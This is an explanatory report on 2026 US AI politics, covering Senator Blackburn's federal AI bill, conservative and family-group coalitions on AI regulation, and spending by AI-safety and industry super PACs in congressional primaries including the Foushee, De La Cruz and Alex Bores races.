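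Her other bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, is much broader. Blackburn published an outline in December 2025, eight days after President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. She published a 291-page draft in March 2026. She said the president had asked her to "take a shot at drafting this," according to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026).

The draft combines many smaller bills, and each part has its own supporters. The table matches some of the provisions summarized in *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) with endorsements collected in *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026), both from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office.

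| Provision | Concern | A supporter who stressed it |
|---|---|---|
| The Kids Online Safety Act and new rules for chatbots | Harm to children | ParentsSOS, a group of bereaved parents |
| Training AI on copyrighted work without permission is not fair use | Artists' incomes | Copyright Alliance |
| Outside audits for political bias | Censorship of conservatives | Article III Project, a conservative legal group |
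| Quarterly reports on layoffs linked to AI | Jobs | Institute for Family Studies, a think tank |
| An Energy Department program to evaluate advanced AI | Loss of control, and use by adversaries as a weapon | AI Policy Network, the lobbying group Mark Beall joined |

Despite its name, the draft was stricter than the president wanted. Two days after Blackburn released it, the White House published a framework that called for light regulation and no new regulator. Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026) compares the two. The White House wanted courts to decide the copyright question, while Blackburn's draft would settle it in favor of artists. Her draft would also repeal Section 230, the law that shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, and would let people harmed by an AI system sue its developer.

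### Defending state laws while replacing them

Blackburn's bill is in some tension with her stand in 2025, but she had never said that states should regulate AI forever. In *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*, Blackburn (2025) argued that states had every right to act "until Congress passes federally preemptive legislation," and gave her own bills as examples. Her tone changed more than her position did. In July she described states as "standing in the gap" to protect people from Big Tech, but by December she was complaining that a "patchwork of state laws" had hindered innovation.

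The December outline would have overridden state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, according to the National Law Review's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026). Laws of this kind include New York's RAISE Act and California's similar law, the ones AI safety groups most wanted to keep. The outline would also have "largely" overridden state laws on digital replicas, the subject of the ELVIS Act.

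The March draft says it does not preempt "generally applicable law," and its child safety title lets states go further than the federal rules. Latham & Watkins considers the draft's preemption more limited than the White House's approach. But generally applicable laws, such as those against fraud, bind every business, so the clause would not by itself protect a state law written specifically for AI developers.

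In exchange, the outline included federal rules on the same subject. Frontier developers would have had to adopt plans for catastrophic risks, report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security and take part in the Energy Department's evaluations. Brad Carson had said he could accept this trade, which helps explain why ARI endorsed the bill after fighting the moratorium.

The coming negotiations were a danger for ARI because the White House wanted the preemption and had little interest in much of the rest. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* quoted Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, who accused the White House of trying to kill state laws "without setting even minimally acceptable federal guardrails."

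A bipartisan House draft in June 2026 focused on catastrophic risk but would have preempted state AI laws for three years. ARI ran ads in Massachusetts urging Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, to oppose a ban on state AI legislation. Brendan Steinhauser, Beall's former partner and now head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's focus but opposed its preemption. He said a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts," according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). ARI and the Alliance had both endorsed Blackburn's bill in April, so neither opposed preemption in every case.

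### The ads and the race for governor

Axios did not report the cost of Public First Action's February ad for Blackburn's two bills, and FEC filings would not show it. The ad ran about six months before a Republican primary that turned out to be close.

Blackburn won the primary in August and the general election in November, when she beat Jerri Green, a Democrat on the Memphis City Council. *Tennessee elects first female governor* (Davis, 2026) reports that her 2.5-point margin was the closest in a Tennessee governor's race in 130 years. She took 45.5% of the vote in a state that normally elects Republicans easily. *Blackburn pivots to affordability after surviving blue wave as Tennessee governor-elect* (Bacallao, 2026) describes her best-known ad, in which she smashed fortune cookies to show defiance of China. It would be hard to attribute either her victory or its narrow margin to AI policy.

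Her victory is also a setback for the people who advertised her bills. She must leave the Senate to take office, according to the Associated Press' *Republican Marsha Blackburn wins election for governor in Tennessee* (2026), so another Republican will have to take over her role on both bills. As governor, she will be able to sign or veto state AI laws, including ones that her federal outline would have overridden.

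### Conservatives with their own reasons

Josh Hawley of Missouri, who will still be in the Senate, is the obvious candidate. He also opposed the moratorium, and several parts of Blackburn's draft came from bills he had sponsored with Democrats, including the GUARD Act, on chatbots and children, and the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue developers. The Energy Department program resembles one he and Blumenthal proposed in 2025, which would require developers to submit their most advanced models for evaluation before release.

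That proposal puts Hawley closer to the AI safety movement than most Republicans. But he also talks about layoffs and families, and he has attacked transhumanism, the hope that technology will let people escape their human limits. Public First Action featured him in its July ads even though he is not up for reelection until 2030.

Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, reaches a large populist audience through his show *War Room*. He endorsed Blackburn's outline in December 2025, saying it would make sure "tech bros can't get rich by exploiting Americans," according to her office's *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He credited her with defeating "AI amnesty," the populists' name for the moratorium. Bannon has gone further than Blackburn or Public First. In October 2025 he signed a statement, organized by the Future of Life Institute, calling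 for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

Mike Davis, who runs the Article III Project, endorsed the same outline for nearly the opposite reason, praising it for ending "the 50-state patchwork" and for resisting what he called speech policing by Democratic states. Davis and Bannon both distrusted technology companies, but Davis also saw state governments as a threat.

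Religious and family groups focused more on children. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies said the bill would hold companies accountable for harming children and for "putting middle class jobs at risk." Concerned Women for America, a Christian women's organization, praised it for putting children's safety ahead of the industry's interests.

In March 2026 several such groups formed the Alliance for a Better Future. Its members include the Institute for Family Studies, the Heritage Foundation and the Family Policy Alliance, according to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026). Its launch video included the question "Are we going to control AI, or is AI going to control us?" The alliance planned to spend at least eight figures on lobbying and advertising that year.

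Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, calls the alliance a "pro-AI group" allied with Leading the Future. That description is hard to reconcile with the alliance's endorsement of Blackburn's bill and its attack on AI companies' political spending when it launched. Gage also reports that the alliance spent about $2 million supporting Republican Senate candidates in Maine, Michigan and Iowa. It may only have been trying to help its party, in which case the spending would be weak evidence of its views on AI.

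Steinhauser's Alliance for Secure AI tries to connect these concerns with catastrophic risk. It opposed both the moratorium and Trump's executive order, and criticized Meta and OpenAI over harm to children, according to the *Alliance for Secure AI* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. In March 2026 it launched JobLoss.ai, a website that counts job losses in which AI was cited as a factor. Steinhauser, a former Tea Party organizer, can make these arguments to conservatives who would ignore a researcher from Berkeley.

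### Common ground and a possible split

These conservatives and the AI safety movement both believe that companies will not police themselves. That belief justifies several policies, regardless of which harm a person fears most. Liability for preventable injuries, for example, gives a developer a reason to test its product, whether the danger is to a teenager talking to a chatbot or to a power grid. Defending states' power to legislate also served both groups as long as Congress had passed nothing.

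Their priorities differ, and a compromise could divide them. A chatbot can be safe for children even if the model behind it can help someone build a weapon. The White House framework would have let states apply general child protection laws to AI but barred them from regulating AI development. People worried mainly about children might accept that, but people worried about catastrophe would lose the state laws that matter most to them. The 2025 compromise was similar, and Blackburn accepted it for a day before withdrawing her support.

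The family groups did not accept the offer in March 2026. *Big Tech in the Crosshairs of New Coalition With Lots to Spend* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the framework did not go far enough for many child safety advocates. The Alliance for a Better Future launched three days after the framework came out.

Competition with China is another source of tension. Blackburn's office promoted her bill as a way to win "the global race for AI supremacy," and the Alliance for a Better Future also spoke of winning. Many people who fear losing control of AI, however, think that racing makes companies careless. Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Network voiced both concerns, warning of superintelligence and then praising the bill for extending America's competitive advantage.

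The conservatives disagree about data centers. According to Gage, the populist right was visible in 2026 largely as voters who had turned against data centers, while Blackburn said in June that the centers would be "a good and important part" of Tennessee's growth.

### Who paid, and the charge of liberal money

Little is publicly known about who funds the conservative side. The Alliance for a Better Future did not name its donors at its launch, and it is unclear who funds Steinhauser's group. Concerned Women for America and the Institute for Family Studies existed long before the fight over AI, so AI donors cannot have created their interest in children, though new funding could have encouraged them to work on chatbots.

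Opponents had more to criticize in the safety groups that lobbied alongside conservatives. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) investigated two of these groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, which were promoting bills in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. All three would have required AI companies to publish safety plans.

Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, said in 2023 that most of its money came from Pierre Omidyar's philanthropies. Omidyar also funds ARI. The Secure AI Project does not disclose its donors, but its leader, Nick Beckstead, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy. Such connections were useful to White House adviser David Sacks, who had been attacking effective altruist funding of AI policy.

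The article's evidence of influence varies in strength. The two groups spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying in Nebraska between January and mid-March, and hired lobbyists there days before a Republican introduced their preferred bill, as groups usually do when they expect a bill. The Utah case looks worse, because Encode gave $10,000 to Republican Representative Doug Fiefia's campaign days before he introduced the bill there, but the donation does not show that he would otherwise have opposed it. Encode said it works with both parties, and the Secure AI Project said voters in all the states where it works overwhelmingly support guardrails.

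### Pressure from the White House and industry

Trump's support did not save the 2025 compromise on the moratorium. Cruz told the Senate that the president had called it "a terrific agreement," but Blackburn had already withdrawn her support. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas then called the moratorium's defeat a win for Republican governors and for Trump's own bill. Republicans could fairly safely oppose Trump on one provision while supporting the rest of his bill.

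*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) describes a second attempt in Congress. That attempt also failed, and the administration then tried to rein in the AI bills in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee, according to the Washington Examiner.

The White House had more success changing what its critics asked for than winning votes in Congress on preemption. Within six months of defeating the moratorium, Blackburn was writing a bill to carry out Trump's call for one national rulebook, and groups that had opposed the moratorium with her were endorsing it. She may have expected such a law anyway and decided that helping to write it was the best way to pass her own bills. However, she refused to give up the duty of care, even after the House voted on a bill without it.

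Industry pressure is harder to trace. Blackburn and Blumenthal said the House package would let "Big Tech" keep using children "as profit centers," but their statement does not show that lobbying removed the duty of care. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that lawmakers were expressing more willingness to regulate AI development by September 2026, so the industry's campaign had at least not stopped them from saying so.

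### Tom Brown's donations

Tom Brown, a cofounder of Anthropic, donated $5,300 to Blackburn's campaign for governor on September 7, 2026, as Shultz (2026) found in *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes*. He also gave $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a super PAC that supports Republican Senate candidates. He appears to have given $25,000 to Project Red TX, which recruits Republicans for local offices in Texas. The Texas filing lists an Anthropic engineer with Brown's full name, middle initial and a San Francisco zip code.

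Brown's earlier donations were small and went to Democrats. He gave $35 to Bernie Sanders in 2016, $250 to a House candidate in Virginia in 2021, and $2,900 in 2022 to Carrick Flynn, the effective altruist who ran for the House in Oregon. His wife, the investor Michelle Valentine, began giving to Republicans in April 2026, two months after the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk.

Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic's Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand*, reads this as Brown's own "conveniently timed rebrand," made while Anthropic needed friends in the Trump administration. Brown had become Anthropic's go-between with the White House. Shultz also cites a Wall Street Journal profile in which people familiar with the matter said the couple privately describe themselves as allies of the Republican Party. Their views may really have changed, but the timing fits Shultz's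 explanation well.

The $250,000 gift to the Senate Leadership Fund is the best evidence for this. The fund supports Republicans regardless of their views on AI, so giving to it is a good way to please the party's leaders but does little to promote regulation.

The gift to Blackburn is more ambiguous, because she had written bills that AI safety groups supported. Shultz thought it was pointless as campaign help, since she had already won her primary and seemed certain to win in November. Her narrow victory makes the gift look more useful now. Still, a donor who wanted her goodwill risked nothing, because she would have stayed in the Senate until 2031 if she had lost. Other Anthropic executives and employees had given to her in a single week in late June, when she was in a close primary and needed the money more. Shultz suspected a coordinated effort or a fundraiser.

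## Party primaries outside New York

By early July 2026, the Public First network had supported candidates in 11 federal races, and only Alex Bores had lost, according to CNBC. Leading the Future had done about as well, with 25 of its 28 candidates already nominated. Both networks mostly chose incumbents and front-runners, which makes their records less impressive. Outside New York, two of Public First's candidates were in real danger of losing: Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, and Carlos De La Cruz, a Texas Republican.

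### Valerie Foushee in North Carolina

Foushee's district, the 4th, includes Durham and Chapel Hill and is so Democratic that the primary normally decides who holds the seat. Her opponent on March 3 was Nida Allam, a Durham County commissioner whom she had beaten easily in 2022. Senator Bernie Sanders and Justice Democrats, a group that supports left-wing challengers, backed Allam. But Foushee was not a conservative Democrat, and Dayen (2026) noted in The American Prospect that the Congressional Progressive Caucus had endorsed her.

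Foushee had served on a bipartisan House task force on AI, and in December 2025 she became a co-chair of the House Democrats' commission on AI. Allam's position on AI focused mainly on data centers. She had signed Sanders's pledge for a national moratorium on building them, and she opposed a developer's plan for one in Apex, a town in the district. Foushee said she did not support the Apex project but that local officials should decide.

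At first, Allam had far more outside help than Foushee. American Priorities, a super PAC formed to counter pro-Israel spending, put nearly $1 million into the race, and other progressive groups added about $500,000. In the last ten days or so, Jobs and Democracy PAC spent about $1.6 million supporting Foushee. Her campaign had reported raising only just over $550,000 by February 11, according to NOTUS's *Rep. Valerie Foushee Defeats a Primary Challenge From the Left*. The PAC's ad presented her as a progressive fighter who would oppose immigration raids and hold President Trump accountable. It did not mention the data center dispute, according to NBC News' *Ads funded by AI industry are flooding the 2026 election*.

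Allam made the money an issue. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on the weekend before the vote, she released an ad linking Foushee's supporters to the war, because the military had reportedly used Anthropic's Claude in the strikes. The public did not yet know about Anthropic's restriction on its gift. This misunderstanding made the network look rich and gave Allam her closing message.

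Foushee won by about 1,200 votes, with 49.2% to Allam's 48.2% in the unofficial count given in Particle.news' *Foushee Edges Allam in NC-4 Democratic Primary After Progressive Challenger Concedes*. When she conceded, Allam wrote, "The AI lobby just bought its first seat in Congress."

She may have been right that the money decided the race. With a margin that small, the ads needed to move only about 600 people from Allam to Foushee, or about $2,700 per vote, which is a modest effect for $1.6 million in a House primary. But Foushee did best among people who voted early or by mail, some of whom had probably voted before the ads began. She also had $600,000 in help from Article One, a PAC with no known connection to AI. And the ads gave Allam something to campaign against, which must have lost Foushee some votes. Outside groups also spent roughly as much on Allam as the AI safety network spent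 on Foushee, so "bought" is a strong word for this race.

The Intercept's *Nida Allam Concedes to Valerie Foushee With Razor-Thin Loss for Progressives* (2026) treated the result as a win for the AI industry. In her victory statement, Foushee promised to regulate AI and pursue other progressive goals. Chris Cooper, a North Carolina political scientist, told NOTUS that AI money did not carry the same stigma among progressive Democrats as money from AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby. He made the comment in March, before the spending on Bores had drawn national attention to AI money in elections.

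### Carlos De La Cruz in Texas

Texas Republicans redrew the 35th District in 2025 to take it from the Democrats. It now covers parts of San Antonio and nearby counties, and Trump would have carried it by about 10 points in 2024, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Eleven Republicans ran in the March primary. John Lujan, a state representative who had helped create the new district, finished first. De La Cruz, an Air Force veteran and kickboxing gym owner whose sister Monica is a member of Congress, finished second. Trump had endorsed De La Cruz, and Governor Greg Abbott had endorsed Lujan, according to Ballotpedia.

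De La Cruz had no voting record on AI. The Texas Tribune reported that on his campaign website he supported developing AI and cryptocurrency, building energy infrastructure, tightening export controls on semiconductors, and improving data protection and security at AI labs. House candidates rarely bring up lab security, but AI safety groups worry that a foreign government could steal a powerful model. The newspaper's summary of his platform included nothing about safety testing, disclosure or state laws. It is not clear whether Lujan disagreed with him about any of this.

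Defending Our Values PAC spent about $480,000 on De La Cruz before the March primary and about $1 million more before the May 26 runoff. His campaign had raised $513,000 by the time The Texas Tribune profiled the race. The runoff ads publicized Trump's endorsement and did not mention AI, according to the Tribune's 2026 report on outside money in the Texas runoffs. De La Cruz won the runoff 57.7% to 42.3% (Washington Examiner, *Johnny Garcia wins Texas Democratic runoff election for 35th District*).

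Trump's endorsement is the obvious explanation for De La Cruz's win, but the PAC's ads probably worked together with it, and nobody can say how much each contributed. On the same day, Senator John Cornyn lost his runoff by 28 points to Ken Paxton, whom Trump had endorsed at the last minute. The San Antonio Report described De La Cruz's win as one of several losses for Republican moderates that night. De La Cruz already had Trump's endorsement when he came second in March, but an endorsement helps only with voters who know about it, and the PAC paid for ads to tell them. He also had other outside help, as AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together spent more than $2 million on him.

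Local anger about outside money focused on the Democratic runoff for the same seat. A new group with apparent Republican ties had spent nearly $1 million on a candidate who had made antisemitic remarks, and Democrats accused Republicans of trying to choose their opponent. An AI safety group's praise for a Trump-backed candidate was a minor issue by comparison.

### The other primaries

The table gives the network's spending in nine other races, using Transformer's totals for the Republican and Democratic PACs as of December 1, 2026. Some totals may include ads for the general election. Mealer's total does, since Transformer's *TX House District 09 Primary* puts support for her in the primary at $636,325.

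| Candidate | Seat | Spent in support | Primary result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celeste Maloy (R) | Utah 3rd | $999,000 | Beat Phil Lyman |
| Rhett Marques (R) | Alabama 2nd | $960,000 | Not confirmed |
| Alexandra Mealer (R) | Texas 9th | $905,000, plus $98,000 against Briscoe Cain | Beat Cain in a runoff, 69% to 31% |
| Scott Singer (R) | Florida 25th | $857,000, plus $740,000 against Daniel Franzese | Not confirmed |
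| Kevin Hern (R) | Oklahoma, Senate | $808,000 | Won |
| John Cowan (R) | Georgia 11th | $759,000 | Won |
| Brian Poindexter (D) | Ohio 7th | $570,000 | Won |
| Colin Allred (D) | Texas 33rd | $400,000 | Beat Representative Julie Johnson in a runoff, 55% to 45% |
| Bob Brooks (D) | Pennsylvania 7th | $263,000 | Won a four-way race with 42% |

Hern, Cowan and Poindexter are counted as winners here because CNBC reported in July that every candidate the group had supported except Bores had won. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), which logs filings through June 22, does not list Marques or Singer, so the PAC seems to have entered those races later. The Republican PAC spent almost $1.6 million on the Florida race, including the ads against Franzese, which is slightly more than it spent on De La Cruz.

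Maloy's race got the most attention because she had worked for Chris Stewart. Her opponent, Lyman, suspected that ordinary politics was behind the PAC's support. "It makes you wonder if he's still really controlling that seat," he said, as quoted in Wieder's *'I got crushed'*. Stewart told the Deseret News (2026) that the PAC had interviewed Maloy about AI like any other candidate. She had some record on the issue. Earlier in the year, the White House had blocked a Utah bill that would have required developers to disclose the risks of new models, and Maloy had acted as a go-between for the state's lawmakers and the administration. Her role doesn't show whether she supported the bill.

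Lyman also complained that Maloy had spoken in favor of AI data centers in a debate without mentioning the PAC. The complaint was a little unfair, since the PAC takes no position on data centers. Maloy led Lyman by 56,610 votes to 27,385 in the preliminary count, according to the Daily Herald's *Utah Republican Primary* (2026).

Allred's race reflects better on the network. Allred, a former congressman from Dallas, wanted export controls on chips and a federal framework that would leave state AI rules in place, which is close to Public First's own program. His website had a chatbot, powered by Claude, that took the form of his puppy. Johnson, the sitting member, said it spread misinformation about Allred's record. She had also called on Congress to regulate AI, so the network was choosing between two Democrats who both wanted rules. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and the House Democratic leader,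 Hakeem Jeffries, both endorsed her, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

### Ricketts, Gottheimer and Wiener

Defending Our Values reported a $251,000 television buy for Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska in February and spent little more on him. Ricketts won his primary on May 12. He was an incumbent with a clear record on chip export controls, and his harder contest was in November, against the independent Dan Osborn. The February ads seem intended more to thank him publicly than to save him from defeat.

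Public First's network bought $300,000 in ads for New Jersey Democrat Josh Gottheimer, according to Dayen. Gottheimer and Foushee were two of the three co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission, and Dayen thought Public First's ads supporting both at least suggested a conflict of interest. Leading the Future endorsed Gottheimer too, in April. Both networks evidently wanted to be on good terms with someone who would help write AI rules, regardless of what rules he favored.

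The network's help for Scott Wiener was much less visible. Wiener, a California state senator running for Congress in San Francisco, wrote SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and SB 53, a weaker bill that Newsom signed the next year. Apart from Bores, no candidate had done more to regulate advanced AI, yet neither of the network's party PACs spent anything on Wiener. In May, Punchbowl News reported that Public First Action had given $500,000 to Abundant Future, a super PAC whose backers included the technology investors Garry Tan and Chris Larsen. By then, Abundant Future had spent $621,000 attacking Saikat Chakrabarti, a progressive rival of Wiener's.

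The network may have thought Wiener would do better without an AI group's name on ads for him, or it may have found an existing local super PAC convenient. A San Francisco voter who saw the attack on Chakrabarti would have had no reason to connect it with AI safety. Anthropic also had a mixed history with Wiener. Shaw (2026), in *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor*, wrote that the company had objected to how SB 1047 would have enforced its rules before any harm occurred, and had lobbied for a looser version.

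### Why the ads left out AI

By August, the Tech Oversight Project had collected more than 175 ads from AI super PACs, and most of them did not discuss AI, as Jenkins (2026) reported in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*. The group cannot capture every digital ad, but reporters who watched the early ads found the same thing. Leading the Future's ads for Chris Gober in Texas called him a "MAGA warrior." Public First's ad for Maloy quoted Trump saying she "will never let you down."

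This is easy to understand for Leading the Future, since most voters are wary of AI and few want a data center nearby. It is more surprising for Public First, because Carson's theory was that the public agreed with him, which would be a reason to say so on television. When NBC News asked, he said that "AI isn't the first thing on every voter's mind" and that people were worried about the cost of living and corruption, which he considered inseparable from AI.

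The first half of that answer is convincing, since an ad has only 30 seconds and groups that care about Israel or cryptocurrency have advertised this way for years. The second half is weaker. If AI were inseparable from the cost of living, an ad could have connected the two, but Public First did not try to do this in its ads for Foushee and De La Cruz.

In North Carolina, there was probably another reason not to run ads praising Foushee's work on AI. They would have drawn attention to data centers, an issue on which she was likely to lose the argument. Many people in her district associated AI with the data center in Apex, and Allam had the simpler position on it. Justice Democrats, which backed Allam, published a poll in which 63% of residents thought data centers hurt their community.

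The network did advertise on AI when it had reason to. Its issue ad for Gottheimer was about AI safeguards, partly because a nonprofit can more easily defend an ad as issue advocacy if the ad is about an issue. The ad was also partly aimed at Gottheimer himself. In Manhattan, where Bores was known for his AI bill, the network advertised the bill.

### What a legislator can learn from such a win

Before the ads came out, Carson had hoped to show politicians that they could support AI rules and survive politically. Foushee's and De La Cruz's victories are poor evidence for that. In the North Carolina primary, the side with the AI money never raised AI with voters, although Darrell West of the Brookings Institution called the race a test of how they felt about it. If the race tested anything of the kind, it tested whether AI money was a liability, and Foushee won by one percentage point. The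 Texas race did not test even that, because hardly anyone was arguing about AI.

A legislator could learn that the network has money and will spend it on short notice. This matters in a House primary, where an outside group can easily outspend the candidates. Outside groups paid for 89% of the nearly $4.6 million in television, radio and digital ads in the 2026 Texas congressional runoffs, compared with 29% in 2020, according to the ad-tracking firm AdImpact. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center told The Texas Tribune that policymakers would probably listen to any industry that had spent heavily and might be afraid to anger it. He was talking about the AI industry, but politicians have the same reason to listen to Public First.

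Ads don't have to be about AI to influence legislators on it. An ad about immigration raids can defeat a legislator as surely as one about AI, and the legislator will know who paid for it. But when the ads are about other issues, the winner has made voters no promise on AI that anyone could later hold them to, and any commitment is between the candidate and the network.

Brian Roberts, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, thought the AI super PACs were electing people who already agreed with them. He warned that new members might have little say over policy, because PAC money does not decide who gets power in Congress. On that view, helping Foushee was a better investment than helping De La Cruz, who would be a freshman with no say over what came to a vote.

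### Were these the right candidates?

Roberts's account assumes that the network's candidates agreed with it, which is doubtful for some of the Republicans, most clearly Mealer. She told The Texas Tribune that she wanted "clear, uniform regulations across the country," with safeguards, and looked forward to enacting Trump's AI framework, which would override many state laws. Leading the Future could have endorsed her whole statement. The network spent about $1 million on her race, including the ads against Cain.

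Leading the Future also supported Hern, which raises a similar doubt. Its Republican arm, American Mission, spent $221,000 on him in June and another $252,901 in July, according to the June log and Citation Needed's *Recent expenditures*. The two groups backing him disagree about preemption, so they can't both be right about how he will vote on it. Both may have been trying to win the goodwill of a man who was likely to become a senator anyway.

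Stewart replied that AI safeguards are "an 80/20 issue" and not very partisan, so a Republican who wants some rules is an ally even if he also praises Trump. The group said it backed Maloy because she had "worked the issue" and shown leadership with Republicans in Congress. There is also a practical argument for this approach, since most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and a law on AI will almost certainly need support from both parties. If the network had helped only Republicans with firm commitments, it would have had few to help. De La Cruz's interest in lab security suggests that some of the others shared part of the agenda.

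That is a fair defense of working with conservatives, but it is a weaker defense of spending $800,000 or more on each of several candidates whose public positions were this vague. For that much money, the network could have asked for a public statement on testing or state laws before it bought any ads. The candidates' answers to its questionnaire would be much better evidence than their ads or websites.

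The other criticism is that the network alienated the left, where support for tough rules on AI companies is strong. Fortune (2026) reported in March that both AI networks had opposed progressive candidates who wanted relatively heavy regulation, and that Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent about $1 million against Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois. According to the log, the PAC did report such spending but had amended the amounts to zero by March 7. Transformer lists no spending by either party PAC against any Democrat. Jobs and Democracy PAC supported Foushee without attacking Allam. The exception to this pattern is the $500,000 that went to Abundant Future, a super PAC outside the network.

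The left was also less united than Allam's supporters suggested. Ocasio-Cortez and New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, declined to endorse her, and the Progressive Caucus backed Foushee. Carson responded in general terms that the network supported candidates who would "fight for working families" as AI spread, and Foushee's record fits that description reasonably well.

Even so, helping Foushee set the network against Allam and her allies in Durham, who wanted to slow the AI industry down, although many of the network's donors feared the same companies. Justice Democrats' email to supporters, *Don't let an AI super PAC buy this election*, called Foushee friendly to AI and Big Tech and did not mention that her benefactor wanted more regulation. Allam had pledged to refuse money from "the AI lobby," and she counted Public First as part of it.

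## The Alex Bores primary in New York's 12th District

Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who had made AI safety his cause, came second in the Democratic primary for the state's 12th House district, in Manhattan, on June 23, 2026. The winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the same law. The Public First network spent more than half of its federal ad money supporting Bores. Super PACs funded largely by people in the technology industry spent about $27 million for or against him, more than two-thirds of it to help him.

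### The candidates

The district covers midtown and upper Manhattan and is one of the richest and most Democratic in the country. Jerry Nadler, first elected to Congress in 1992, was retiring, and whoever won the primary was almost certain to win in November.

Bores represented part of the East Side in the State Assembly. He has a master's degree in computer science and worked for four years at Palantir, which he says he quit over its work for immigration enforcement (Gizmodo, *The New York Democratic Primaries Are Also a Battleground*). His best-known achievement was the RAISE Act, which makes large AI developers report on their safeguards against catastrophes that could injure more than 50 people, such as the release of an engineered virus (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *OpenAI's backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator*). In Congress, he wanted to write similar transparency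 rules into federal law, protect children from chatbots, and tax the use of AI by companies. He also proposed an "AI Dividend" to pay people whose jobs AI had replaced.

Lasher, an assemblyman from the Upper West Side, was Nadler's choice to succeed him. Governor Kathy Hochul, Lasher's former boss, also endorsed him. She had signed the RAISE Act, but only after getting its requirements weakened. The other well-known candidates were Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, and George Conway, a former Republican lawyer known for attacking Donald Trump. Four more people were on the ballot.

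None of the leading candidates was an obvious ally for Leading the Future. Lasher had co-sponsored Bores's bill and supported a moratorium on building data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Schlossberg had called the RAISE Act "watered down." Gizmodo suggests that this is why Leading the Future endorsed nobody in the race. It could only campaign against Bores, and at most it could hope to replace the law's author with one of its co-sponsors. The spending makes more sense as a warning to other legislators, which is how Bores and his supporters understood it, than as a way to change one vote in the House.

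### From October to June

- October 2025: Bores enters the race. Several of his opponents are better known, as The Verge (2026) recounts.
- Late 2025: Leading the Future names Bores as its first target.
- December 2025: Leading the Future's Democratic super PAC, Think Big, spends $120,000 on an attack ad for television and the internet. Hochul signs the RAISE Act.
- February 9, 2026: Nadler endorses Lasher, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D)*.
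- February 19: Bloomberg Government reports that Public First's Democratic super PAC, Jobs and Democracy PAC, is spending its first $450,000 on Bores. Think Big has already spent $1.1 million against him.
- May 7: JTA's *Potentially carving out left lane, Bores nabs backing of Bernie Sanders-affiliated group* (2026) reports an endorsement from the left.
- May 21: An Emerson College poll finds Bores and Lasher about even.
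- June 4: Transformer's tracker shows $4.17 million from Think Big and $3.01 million from Jobs and Democracy PAC.
- June 10: Think Big reports that its total has reached $6.46 million, in its *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026).
- June 17: Brown and colleagues put Think Big at $7.6 million and Public First's spending at more than $6 million.
- June 23: Lasher wins.

The May endorsement meant that the network and part of the left supported the same candidate in Manhattan. In North Carolina, Sanders had supported Nida Allam while the network paid for ads for her opponent.

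Jobs and Democracy PAC spent about $15 million in total, apparently about four-fifths of it in the last three weeks. The true share may be a little lower because trackers can run some days behind the filings. New York has nine days of early voting, so some people had already voted when the PAC spent its last few million dollars.

The PAC may have had little choice but to advertise late. Its opponent nearly doubled its own spending in the first half of June, and some of the money for a response, including the $2.4 million from five AI company employees, did not arrive until the second week. But voters had heard a great deal about Bores by then, so the late ads probably helped him less than earlier ones would have.

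### Who spent what

The figures in this table come from different dates, because no single count covers all five groups.

| Group | Main backers | Position on Bores | Amount | Date and basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big | Leading the Future | Against | $8.15 million | June 23, Transformer's count |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Public First Action and the Public First super PAC | For | About $15 million | December 1, Transformer's count |
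| You Can Push Back | Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire | For | $1.9 million, of about $3.5 million pledged | June 4, Transformer's count; pledge reported June 17 |
| DREAM NYC | Mostly Daniel Ziegler, an Anthropic researcher | For | $1.67 million | June 10, FEC filing |
| Guardrails Alliance | Unions and technology workers | For | $250,000 | Mid-June, announced ad purchase |

The groups supporting Bores spent between $18.8 million and $20.4 million in total, depending on how much of his pledge Larsen had spent. This is consistent with *Why corporate AI super PACs spent $27 million on a local election* (Nguyen, 2026), which gives an election-day figure of $19.4 million for Jobs and Democracy PAC, DREAM NYC and You Can Push Back. City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026) uses Politico's tally of about $18 million for Bores and about $8 million against him.

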